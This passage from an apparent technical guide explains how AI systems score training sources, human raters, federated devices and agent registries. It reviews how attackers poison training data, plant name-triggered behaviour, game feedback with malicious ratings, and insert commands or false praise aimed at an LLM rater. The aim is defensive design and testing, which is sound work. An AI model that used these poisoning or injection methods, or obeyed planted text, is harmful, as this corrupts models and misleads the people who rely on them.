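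Lowering a source's weight reduces the number of planted pages in the training data only in proportion. If the developer halves the weight, an attacker who plants 500 pages will still get about 250 into the data. Raising the weight of a trusted source may make matters worse, because the model then trains several times on any page planted there. Souly and colleagues used distinct documents, so it is uncertain how much repeating one would add to the attack's effect.

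Getting pages into the training data is a separate obstacle. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 crawled pages to place 250. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that.

Graf and colleagues also tested a subtler effect, a preference for one company over its competitor. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without planted text. After both models received further training to follow instructions, with no planted text, the figures fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the preference at this stage than smaller ones, which is reassuring, although the largest model tested was small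 by current standards.

General damage to a model's quality follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted text grew. The loss was roughly

loss of quality = *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here the share does matter, so reducing the weight of a careless source should help. Source weights therefore seem better suited to limiting ordinary bad writing and widespread errors than to stopping a small, deliberate attack.

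In fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, the evidence is more mixed. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted examples that made a model favour a country or person without ever mentioning it. The attack's success depended on the share of planted examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. But none of 11 defences that inspected or altered the data reliably stopped it. One defence had another model rewrite every answer, and another used a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. If a judge with that much information can't identify the planted examples, ordinary checks of a source's accuracy are unlikely to.

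Clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told one copy of a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Their explanation is that the clean lists gave the model a contrast, so it connected German with the name instead of the task.

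Given that result, testing each source by training a separate model on it, as the Common Pile's developers did, could miss a backdoor that appears only when the source is mixed with others. Developers therefore also need to test the finished model. If they find a problem, labels showing where each document came from will help them trace it.

Graf and colleagues suggest precautions that require fewer resources. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find added text. These measures extend the idea of keeping separate records for articles and comments to training data.

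### Scoring the people who rate answers

After a model is trained on documents, developers use people's ratings to adjust how it answers. Some raters are paid to compare answers, and others are ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often assume that one dishonest user can't do much harm, because thousands of honest ratings will dilute the false ones.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on small open models. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then upvoted that statement. In the main test, 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious. After training, the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly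 changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious, it went back to what it had said before about the invented animal. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false information. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

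Diluting the malicious ratings gave little protection in the multiple-choice tests. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. The training method made a large difference. With a second common method, the model gave the false statement about the animal in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that these tests didn't include.

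A company can score paid raters by mixing hidden test items with their normal work. Each test item has an answer that experts have already checked. Suppose a rater chooses between two answers at a time and gets 17 of 20 test items right. The Beta formula gives a score of 18/22, or 0.82. Somebody who clicks at random will score about 0.5, so that score should carry no weight. For a choice between two answers, a simple rule is

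weight = 2 × score − 1

The careful rater gets a weight of 0.64 and the random clicker gets zero.

Test items work only if raters can't recognise them. They also need to cover the subjects on which a rater might be dishonest. A rater who judges arithmetic fairly but always prefers answers that praise a particular company will pass a test that covers only arithmetic.

Scoring raters by their agreement with each other is cheaper, because the company doesn't have to prepare answers. It can give the same pair of responses to several people and score each person by how often they agree with the rest, or use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each rater's typical errors. But a pharmacist who notices a mistake in a confident answer gets a lower score if two other raters prefer that answer. Agreement also means less on questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

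Neither method works well for ordinary users, who choose their own questions and are often the only people to see a particular answer. A developer could instead ask trusted reviewers to recheck a random sample of each account's ratings before using them in training. If half of an account's ratings are dishonest, a sample of ten will include at least one dishonest rating 99.9% of the time. The reviewers still have to recognise that the rating is dishonest, which is easier when it concerns a false headline than a subtle flaw in a program.

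### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

Simple agreement also fails when most raters belong to the same political camp. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to correct for this. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if its score is high enough. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that the system has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and that it recalculates the main scores every hour.

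*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula. The model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of the note, which is the score X uses.
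- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The program infers viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best reproduce those ratings, and people who tend to disagree end up on opposite sides of zero. When a rater and a note are on the same side, *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is positive, which raises the rating the model predicts. The note's helpfulness score rises only if it gets support that shared viewpoints and raters' generosity can't explain. X shows a note if that score is at least 0.40.

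Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all the raters are equally generous, and the two camps are at +1 and −1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | First camp | Second camp | Plain average | Note's position *f*ₙ | Helpfulness *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 9 of 9 say helpful | 0 of 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

For note 1, the model has to predict 1 for the first camp (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 for the second (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). Note 2 has a lower average but twice the helpfulness score, because both camps like it.

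The real system also applies strong shrinkage. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that every note starts with the equivalent of about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With ten real ratings, note 2 would score only 0.32, and it would need about 18 ratings with the same balance to reach 0.40. The model also penalises high helpfulness values five times as heavily as strong viewpoints, so it tends to attribute support to viewpoint. As a result, another "helpful" rating from a like-minded person can lower a note's score.

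Raters also have records. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a filter that removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions. A note that scores low enough is classed as not helpful, which can harm the standing of its author and of everyone who rated it helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts that threshold at −0.05, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* at −0.08. These penalties discourage careless ratings but may lead raters to guess what the system will decide. A rater who is right before everyone else can lose standing, just as the *Courier* would for being first to report a true story.

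The score measures agreement across viewpoints, not accuracy, so a false note can pass if both camps believe it, and a correct one can fail if one camp dislikes it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's model represents viewpoints on a single scale to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. A single scale may miss a second disagreement that is largely unrelated to the first, such as one over religion in a country divided mainly over taxes.

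An AI developer could use the same formula to decide which answers on contested subjects to reward in training. The main difficulty is that the formula needs each item to be rated by many people who have also rated other items in common. Thousands of people may see the same post on X, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot reply, so the developer would have to show selected answers to a panel of people with different views.

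### Patterns across many conversations

Some dishonest behaviour is visible only in the record of a whole account or group of accounts. Each of the 200 malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main test might look like an ordinary click, but together they would show one user repeatedly rewarding the same false claim. If the developer counted at most five ratings per account on any one claim, the attacker would need 40 accounts to have the same effect.

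The next step is to look for accounts that act together. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X looks for groups of people who tend to rate the same notes, and waits for more ratings before settling the status of a note that at first seems helpful. An AI developer could similarly compare which claims different accounts reward, when they reward them and how similar their prompts are. As with copied websites, rewarding the same unusual mistake is better evidence that accounts are connected than rewarding the same true claim. But students working on the same class exercise may look coordinated without doing anything wrong.

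Misuse can also be spread over many conversations, for example if somebody divides a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Suppose a detector flags 2% of ordinary users' conversations and 10% of conversations by people who divide tasks this way. One flag makes misuse five times as likely as before. Eight flags in 100 conversations multiply the odds by

(0.10 / 0.02)⁸ × (0.90 / 0.98)⁹² ≈ 155

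If only one account in 1,000 is misusing the system, an account with this record still has only about a 13% chance of being one of them. Blocking every account with this record would mostly punish innocent people, such as security researchers and novelists. A record like this justifies a closer look by a person, and perhaps leaving the account's ratings out of training in the meantime.

AI companies' training disclosures give little detail about such records. Anthropic's page on Claude Sonnet 5.5 states that the training data may include user feedback, bug reports, and data that users have explicitly allowed Anthropic to use. It lists deduplication and classification as cleaning methods, which can remove repeated text and unwanted kinds of content. Neither method requires a record of who supplied the feedback, so they might not catch 40 accounts that reward the same false claim in different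 words.

### Devices that send model updates

In *federated learning*, the developer does not see the training data. Each device, such as a phone, trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only an *update*, a list of suggested changes to the model's parameters. A server combines the updates and sends out the new model. This keeps private text on the phone, but the server can't check that text for mistakes or planted material, so it has to score each device by its updates.

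Two well-known methods do this by comparing the directions of the updates using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

FoolsGold, which *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced, penalises devices whose updates are suspiciously similar. It assumes that honest people have different data, while an attacker's fake devices all push towards the same goal. In each round, the server does the following:

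1. Add up all the updates that each device *i* has sent so far, giving *H*ᵢ.
2. Compute the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between *H*ᵢ and *H*ⱼ for every pair, and let *v*ᵢ be device *i*'s highest similarity to any other device.
3. If *v*ⱼ is greater than *v*ᵢ, multiply *s*ᵢⱼ by *v*ᵢ / *v*ⱼ. This "pardoning" step protects honest devices that happen to resemble a fake one.
4. Set *a*ᵢ = 1 − (the highest *s*ᵢⱼ), then divide every *a*ᵢ by the largest one.
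5. Set the device's weight to ln(*a*ᵢ / (1 − *a*ᵢ)) + 0.5, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
6. Multiply each update by its device's weight and add the results to the model.

*FLTrust* (2020) compares every update with one that the server has computed itself from a small trusted dataset. If the server's update is *g*₀ and the device's is *g*ᵢ, then

trust score *T*ᵢ = the cosine similarity of *g*ᵢ and *g*₀, or 0 if it is negative

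combined update = the sum of *T*ᵢ × (|*g*₀| / |*g*ᵢ|) × *g*ᵢ, divided by the sum of all *T*ᵢ

The fraction |*g*₀| / |*g*ᵢ| gives every update the same length, so a device can't gain influence by sending an enormous one.

Suppose four phones are training a two-parameter model to suggest the next word on a keyboard. Phones A and B are honest, and C and D belong to an attacker. In the first round, the server's own update is (1, 0).

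| Phone | Update | FoolsGold weight | FLTrust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |

A plain average of the four updates gives (−1.15, 1.95), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FoolsGold excludes C and D because they are identical, and adds A and B for a total of (1.4, −0.2). FLTrust excludes C and D because they point away from the server's update, and its result is (0.71, 0).

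FoolsGold fails if the attacker has only phone C. No other phone resembles C, so C gets full weight and the total becomes (−1.6, 3.8). In tests on real data, FoolsGold stopped 990 fake devices from overwhelming ten honest ones, but it did worst against a single attacker. Its designers recommend combining it with a method that removes isolated outliers.

FoolsGold's designers also tried to defeat it themselves. Attackers who knew the method could disguise their updates and send harmful ones only when these differed enough from each other. This worked if the attacker had enough fake devices, which in one setting meant at least ten for every honest device. *XFED* (2026), a study of a newer attack, reports that FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and got worse again when they made up a large share.

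FLTrust did better in that study. In one of its original tests, on handwritten digits with 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, its error rate was 5% without an attack and at most 6% with one. The error rate of a method that takes the median of the updates rose from 6% to 43% under one of the same attacks. FLTrust used a trusted dataset of only 100 examples.

But those examples had to be reasonably typical. When 60% of them showed the same digit, the error rate under the strongest attack was 13%. When 80% did, the error rate was 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Without an attack, the model trained with the 80% dataset had an error rate of only 11%, so a developer might not notice the problem until somebody exploited it.

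A later attack defeated FLTrust even without a skewed dataset. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes malicious devices whose updates push the model in a consistent direction every round. Many of these updates received high trust scores, and their small effects added up and badly damaged the model. FLTrust calculates each score from the current round alone, so it cannot detect a pattern across rounds. Keeping a history might help, but a malicious device that had scored well in every round would also have a good history.

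Both methods can also reject honest devices. For example, a fifth phone, E, might belong to a chemist who types many words that other people rarely use. Its update, (0, 1), is at right angles to the server's, so FLTrust gives it a score of zero. FoolsGold calculates a similarity of 0.8 between E and the attacker's phones. Pardoning reduces this to 0.64, but E's final weight is still zero. Phone A's weight also falls, from 1 to 0.70, because its update partly resembles E's.

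This also happens outside invented examples. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research showing that standard defences can remove honest devices with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that methods that reward devices for improving the model's average performance also undervalue rare data, even when the model needs that data to work well for everyone.

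The most direct remedy for the chemist's phone is a more varied trusted dataset. Google has asked employees to type on its Gboard keyboard to create a trusted dataset, but a group like that may include few chemists. The server could also give unusual updates a small weight at first and test whether they improve suggestions for the people who sent them. The test would require examples of those people's typing, or would have to run on their phones, where an attacker could falsify the result.

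## Testing whether the score can be gamed

Once a score decides which sources an AI system reads, a source's owner can make money by raising it or by lowering a competitor's. A builder should therefore try to game the score before relying on it. The tests should measure how much each attack costs, how many wrong answers reach users before the score adjusts, and how many honest sources the defences harm.

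### The main attacks and what limits them

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, sort attacks into five classes:

- *Self-promotion* falsely raises the attacker's own score.
- *Whitewashing* gets rid of a bad record, often by returning under a new name.
- *Slander* lowers somebody else's score with false reports.
- *Orchestrated attacks* combine these, with different identities playing different roles.
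- *Denial of service* stops the system from computing or delivering scores.

One party can carry out most of these attacks by posing as many, which is called a Sybil attack. The survey discusses camouflage (behaving well until trusted) under whitewashing. It predates today's language models, so it doesn't cover text written to sway a model that rates sources. The closest attack it does cover is self-promotion.

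| Attack | What it looks like in the record | What limits it | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | A long run of good results, then errors | Faster decay, alarms, separate scores for topics | Honest sources lose standing after a few mistakes or a quiet period |
| New name | A newcomer that resembles a source with a bad record | Low starting trust, entry fees, one identity per person | Honest newcomers wait or pay, and people lose some anonymity |
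| Sybil attack | Many accounts with the same funder, scores or wording | Grouping accounts, trusted starting points | Unrelated people can end up in one group, and outsiders have little say |
| Mutual praise | A group whose members rate each other highly and deal with few others | Proof of use, a cap on each group's weight | Small specialist communities look the same |
| Slander | Low ratings that arrive together and contradict other evidence | Proof of use, a cap on each rater's influence | Genuine complaints count for less |
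| Text aimed at the rating model | High ratings for results that later prove wrong | Outside checks, hiding the source's own text from the model | Ratings cost more and cover fewer qualities |

Some of these limits work against each other. A score that reacts quickly to bad reports catches a camouflaged source sooner, but it also gives slanderers more power. Ignoring all bad reports would prevent slander, but it would also keep honest users from warning others. Requiring proof of use, such as a receipt, stops strangers from rating a tool they have never used, but it doesn't stop partners who actually trade with each other from exchanging praise, a pattern that researchers observed on the file-sharing network Maze.

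Larger groups can hide collusion better. Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which one team behaves well and props up the scores of a second team that cheats. When the cheating team's scores fall too low, the teams swap roles. Two members may never deal with each other directly, so a search for closely linked groups whose members praise each other can miss them.

An attacker who knows the cut-off can also stay just above it. If a system accepts any source that scores over 0.8, a source can be wrong almost one time in five indefinitely, and can lie only on the questions where lying benefits the attacker. Its score would resemble that of a careless but acceptable newspaper. Only a closer look at the record would show that the errors all concern one product or person.

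### Cairn's simulation

Chard and colleagues tested the formula behind Cairn, their rating service for AI agents, by simulating a community with dishonest members. At each step, an agent picks another, gives it a task and then rates it. The researchers ran the simulation with 100 different random starting points and shrank the scores slightly more than the live service does. The agents followed six scripts:

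| Type of agent | How it answers | How it rates others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correctly | Truthfully |
| Faulty | Correctly some of the time | Truthfully |
| Persistent liar | Always wrongly | Truthfully |
| Slanderer | Always wrongly | Gives everyone 0 |
| Colluder | Correctly, but only for its own group | Gives its group 1 and everyone else 0 |
| Camouflaged | Correctly at first, then always wrongly | Truthfully |

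With honest ratings, the scores were accurate. The faulty agents' final scores differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average.

Within the simulated period, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that turned bad, and it detected the rest in longer runs. These agents were wrong every time after they turned, which makes them easier to catch than a source that lies selectively. The 95% figure also doesn't show how many wrong answers they gave before Cairn detected them, which a builder should measure separately.

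Detection didn't last, either. When agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, a caught agent received few requests, so its bad ratings decayed and its score recovered. Other agents then tried it again, and Cairn had to detect it again. With the live service's three-day half-life and the simulation's shrinkage, an agent with five fresh failures scores 0.32. After nine days without requests, it scores 0.49, almost the same as a newcomer, even though it has kept its name.

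The researchers measured how well Cairn identified persistent liars with a number called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of accused agents that really are liars, with *recall*, the share of all liars that the system accuses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are ten liars and the system accuses eight agents, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1. The result for Cairn depended heavily on how agents chose whom to ask:

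| Rule for choosing an agent | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The third rule is the kind of filter many builders would use, and it almost eliminated detection. Cairn's F1 was 0.07, which means it identified fewer than one liar in 25, even if it accused no honest agents. Under Cairn's formulas, a single failure takes a new agent's score to 0.47, with a confidence of only 0.17. If the filter then stops requests to that agent, the system never collects enough ratings to tell a liar from an honest agent that failed once by chance.

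The filter kept requests away from the liars, so the low F1 doesn't mean that they fooled many users. The harm falls mainly on honest agents that start badly and get no second chance. The system can avoid this by testing excluded sources without using their answers. If it handles 1,000 requests a day and excludes 20 sources, it can test each source once a day by copying 2% of the requests and sending each copy to a different source. With the same half-life and shrinkage, one test a day is enough to keep each source's confidence above 0.4.

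Slanderers caused almost no false accusations while they were a small minority, but as they approached half of the raters, Cairn wrongly accused nearly all the honest agents. Colluding groups were also easy to catch under random selection, but detection collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

The cut-off probably explains why the failure looks so sudden. If all raters are equally active and 40% of them always give zero, a source that is never wrong averages 0.60. That score is far too low, but a test with a cut-off of 0.5 counts no error. A system that accepts only scores above 0.8 would reject the same source if a fifth of the raters always gave zero. Builders should therefore run this test with the cut-off they intend to use.

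### New names and invented identities

None of Cairn's six scripts lets an agent open extra accounts. On the open internet, an attacker who lacks a majority can try to create one by opening more accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but it makes a count of agents a poor measure of independent opinion.

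*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these assumptions is that all participants have similar resources. A system could make every new account solve a slow computing puzzle, for example, but an attacker with a data centre could solve thousands.

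New names also let people escape punishment. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and banished her, she turned up in other groups with new stories.

One analysis models the problem as a game between strangers who can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. With permanent names, everyone can keep cooperating, because other players will punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point and avoid punishment by returning under a new name.

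Cooperation can survive if newcomers are treated worse than established players. Suppose established players cheat each newcomer once. Someone who cheats and then takes a new name gains 1 point from cheating but loses 2 under the new name, getting −1 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this. As long as names are free, honest newcomers have to bear a loss because some newcomers are dishonest.

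A new source spends time with a low or uncertain score before it can earn a higher one. A source whose score falls below a newcomer's has a reason to start again under a new name. If newcomers start at 0.5, scores far below that will mostly belong to sources that can't change their names or haven't done so.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which allows everyone to trust newcomers but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which gives each person a single pseudonym per community. Encryption can keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, but somebody still has to make sure that nobody gets two. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combines certified identities for AI agents with deposits that the system can seize for dishonest feedback.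 This scheme also depends on an authority that everyone accepts.

### Why trusted starting points help

Another approach is to make scores *Sybil-proof*, so that fake identities bring no advantage. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful score can be Sybil-proof if it is *symmetric*, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of links or ratings and not on who the participants are.

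An attacker can game a symmetric formula, which scores sites only by the pattern of links between them, by copying the web. Suppose the attacker creates a fake copy of every real site and reproduces all the links. The fake sites then have the same pattern of links as the real ones, so the formula must give each fake site the same score as its original. The attacker can then use the fake copy of whichever site scores highest.

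An asymmetric score treats some sources as special from the start, such as the hand-checked seeds in TrustRank or the sources that a particular user already trusts. The copied web contains none of them. But an attacker who takes over a seed can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

Asymmetry alone isn't enough. In the earlier TrustRank example, one link planted in the *Northgate Courier*'s comments gave a pill shop more trust than the public library. *Maximum flow* limits this by capping how much trust each link can carry. Suppose the town council is trusted and can pass up to 10 units of trust to the *Courier*, which can pass up to 2 to a directory where the attacker lists a tool. The attacker can add a thousand fake tools that all link to each other, but together they will never receive more than 2 units.

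*AgentValve* (2026), a system for authorising payments between AI agents, uses capped links in this way. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* by Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, aimed at Sybil attacks that bring the attacker especially large benefits.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 66 million payments by AI agents. It rates each provider separately for each buyer by following chains of payments from the buyer's existing network to the provider. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' ratings, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule that recommends what similar buyers use. However, the payments averaged only about nine cents, so the cost in dollars may still be low. A good new provider is also unlikely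 to get a rating until somebody connected to the buyer has paid it.

### ERC-8004, an open registry for agents

These attacks matter wherever AI agents look up strangers before paying them. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for these lookups on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. The owner can easily get around that rule by rating the agent from another account.

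*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | Typical cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
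| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Some reviewers' accounts received their first money from the same source. This is good evidence that the accounts are connected but not proof, because an exchange or an employer may fund accounts for many unrelated people. The ratings add to the suspicion. One reviewer on the Base blockchain rated the same agent 1,181 times, and some groups of reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a completed task.

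The registry can return a plain average of the ratings, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to *t* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this. Even with that limit, one extra rating of 100 would be enough to raise a typical agent's average to 90, because most agents have few ratings.

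The standard includes a warning against unfiltered averages and leaves other services to decide which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues found that the intended system for rating reviewers did not exist yet. They recommend tying ratings to payments, capping the combined weight of accounts with the same funder, and replacing the average with a median. With a median, an attacker would have to control about half of an agent's ratings, which is hard if the agent has a thousand ratings but easy if it has two.

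Another recommendation is to make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, but that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

### A limit on the damage each rater can do

A system can limit the harm from dishonest ratings without identifying the dishonest raters. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises one method for doing this, the *influence limiter*, which Resnick and Sami published in 2007. It gives each rater an allowance that grows when their ratings improve the system's predictions and shrinks when their ratings make the predictions worse. The method limits how far each rating can move a prediction, so that if the rating proves wrong, the damage stays within the rater's allowance.

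Each new rater starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake identities the system should withstand and *c* is the total damage the builder will accept. The *n* identities together can't do more than *c* in net damage, however they behave.

In a simplified example, let *c* be 1 and *n* be 100, so that a new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system measures damage as an increase in squared error. It currently puts the chance that a tool will work at 0.5, and the rater says 0.9. Moving the prediction to 0.9 would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81 if the tool failed, an increase far larger than the allowance, so the system moves the prediction only to 0.51. If the tool works, the rater's allowance roughly doubles. After seven correct ratings like this one, the eighth counts in full.

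If the builder wants protection against 10,000 identities instead of 100, an honest rater needs 14 correct ratings instead of seven. The number rises slowly because the allowance doubles with each early correct rating. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to the logarithm of *n*/*c*, and that any method with the same protection must sometimes lose about that much. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of identities, because doing so would mean ignoring every honest rater too.

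A camouflaged rater can build up an allowance with honest ratings and then use it to lie, but the net damage still can't exceed the starting allowance. This limit protects well when good and bad ratings matter about equally. It protects much less when one lie outweighs hundreds of honest ratings, as with postmark-mcp, the email tool that copied its users' messages to its developer. The method also measures only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker might still use ratings to mislead later predictions.

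### Checking the answer as well as the record

A source with a good record could still be lying now. In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question and the system combines their answers. MiniRep, a system by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), compares the answers before relying on any agent's record.

In one example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9, which is (3, −1). Seven give the correct answer, but three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 5 and each honest one 2, the wrong answer wins 15 to 14.

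MiniRep adds three steps to the vote:

1. It compares each answer with the others, and a small language model estimates whether the answer is correct. Another program looks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions.
2. It adjusts the weights from the agents' records according to these checks, and caps the combined weight of agents built on the same model. It then selects seven of the ten agents for a weighted vote.
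3. After settling on an answer, it updates the agents' records for the next question.

If the checks halved the malicious agents' weights, the correct answer would win by 14 to 7.5.

The researchers used 100 tasks of each of three kinds, and three of the ten agents were malicious. They tried seven attacks, including some in which the malicious agents first earned a good record. They varied the attack, the mix of models and the choice of malicious agents to create 112 conditions for each kind of task. The table shows the results, in percent, for MiniRep and the best of seven other methods.

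| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Python programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Naming emotions in text, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Naming emotions in text, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

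On the attacked mathematics tasks, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. But it was already 7.5 points ahead without an attack, and it lost 4.80 points when attacked. The Beta score, its best competitor under attack, lost at most 4.88. MiniRep was clearly better at combining answers to these problems, but the averages provide little evidence that it resisted attacks better. Unlike the other methods, MiniRep also had a model check the current answers, which may account for much of its lead.

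Without an attack, results on the other tasks were mixed. Some differences are too small to mean much. For example, MiniRep's programming score was slightly higher with malicious agents than without them. On programming tasks where the attackers first built up a good record, MiniRep beat the best other method by only one to three points in five of eight conditions and tied with it in two.

The cap on related agents assumes that the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where a registry provides the information, and a company that runs all the agents would know. In an open registry, agents describe themselves, so an attacker can lie about which model its agents use. Many agents don't provide a usable description. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of ERC-8004 agents had a valid registration file listing at least one working address.

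The tests also replayed saved answers without any debate. In a real debate, malicious agents could try to persuade the honest ones to change their answers before the vote.

### Text aimed at the rating model

If a language model rates the sources, an attacker can write for that model. A tool could end a false result with a note that experts have verified it and that it deserves full marks. Cairn's rule of giving 0.0 to content that issues instructions works only if the model recognises the instructions. Cairn flagged 18 attempts on Moltbook, but that count excludes any that succeeded, because they would have looked like ordinary high ratings.

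The raters in Cairn's simulation followed fixed scripts, so its results don't cover this attack. A builder can test for it with 100 tool results known to be wrong. The model rates each result unchanged, then again with an added command, a false certificate or praise from an invented expert. If the added text raises the average rating, the model is open to this attack. The test should also include honest articles about such attacks, because the model may give them zero for quoting examples.

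Outside checks, such as whether a program ran, avoid this problem, but they can't show how clear or well argued a page is. If the builder needs a model to rate those qualities, people should recheck some of its ratings, starting with sources whose scores have risen quickly.

### A test plan

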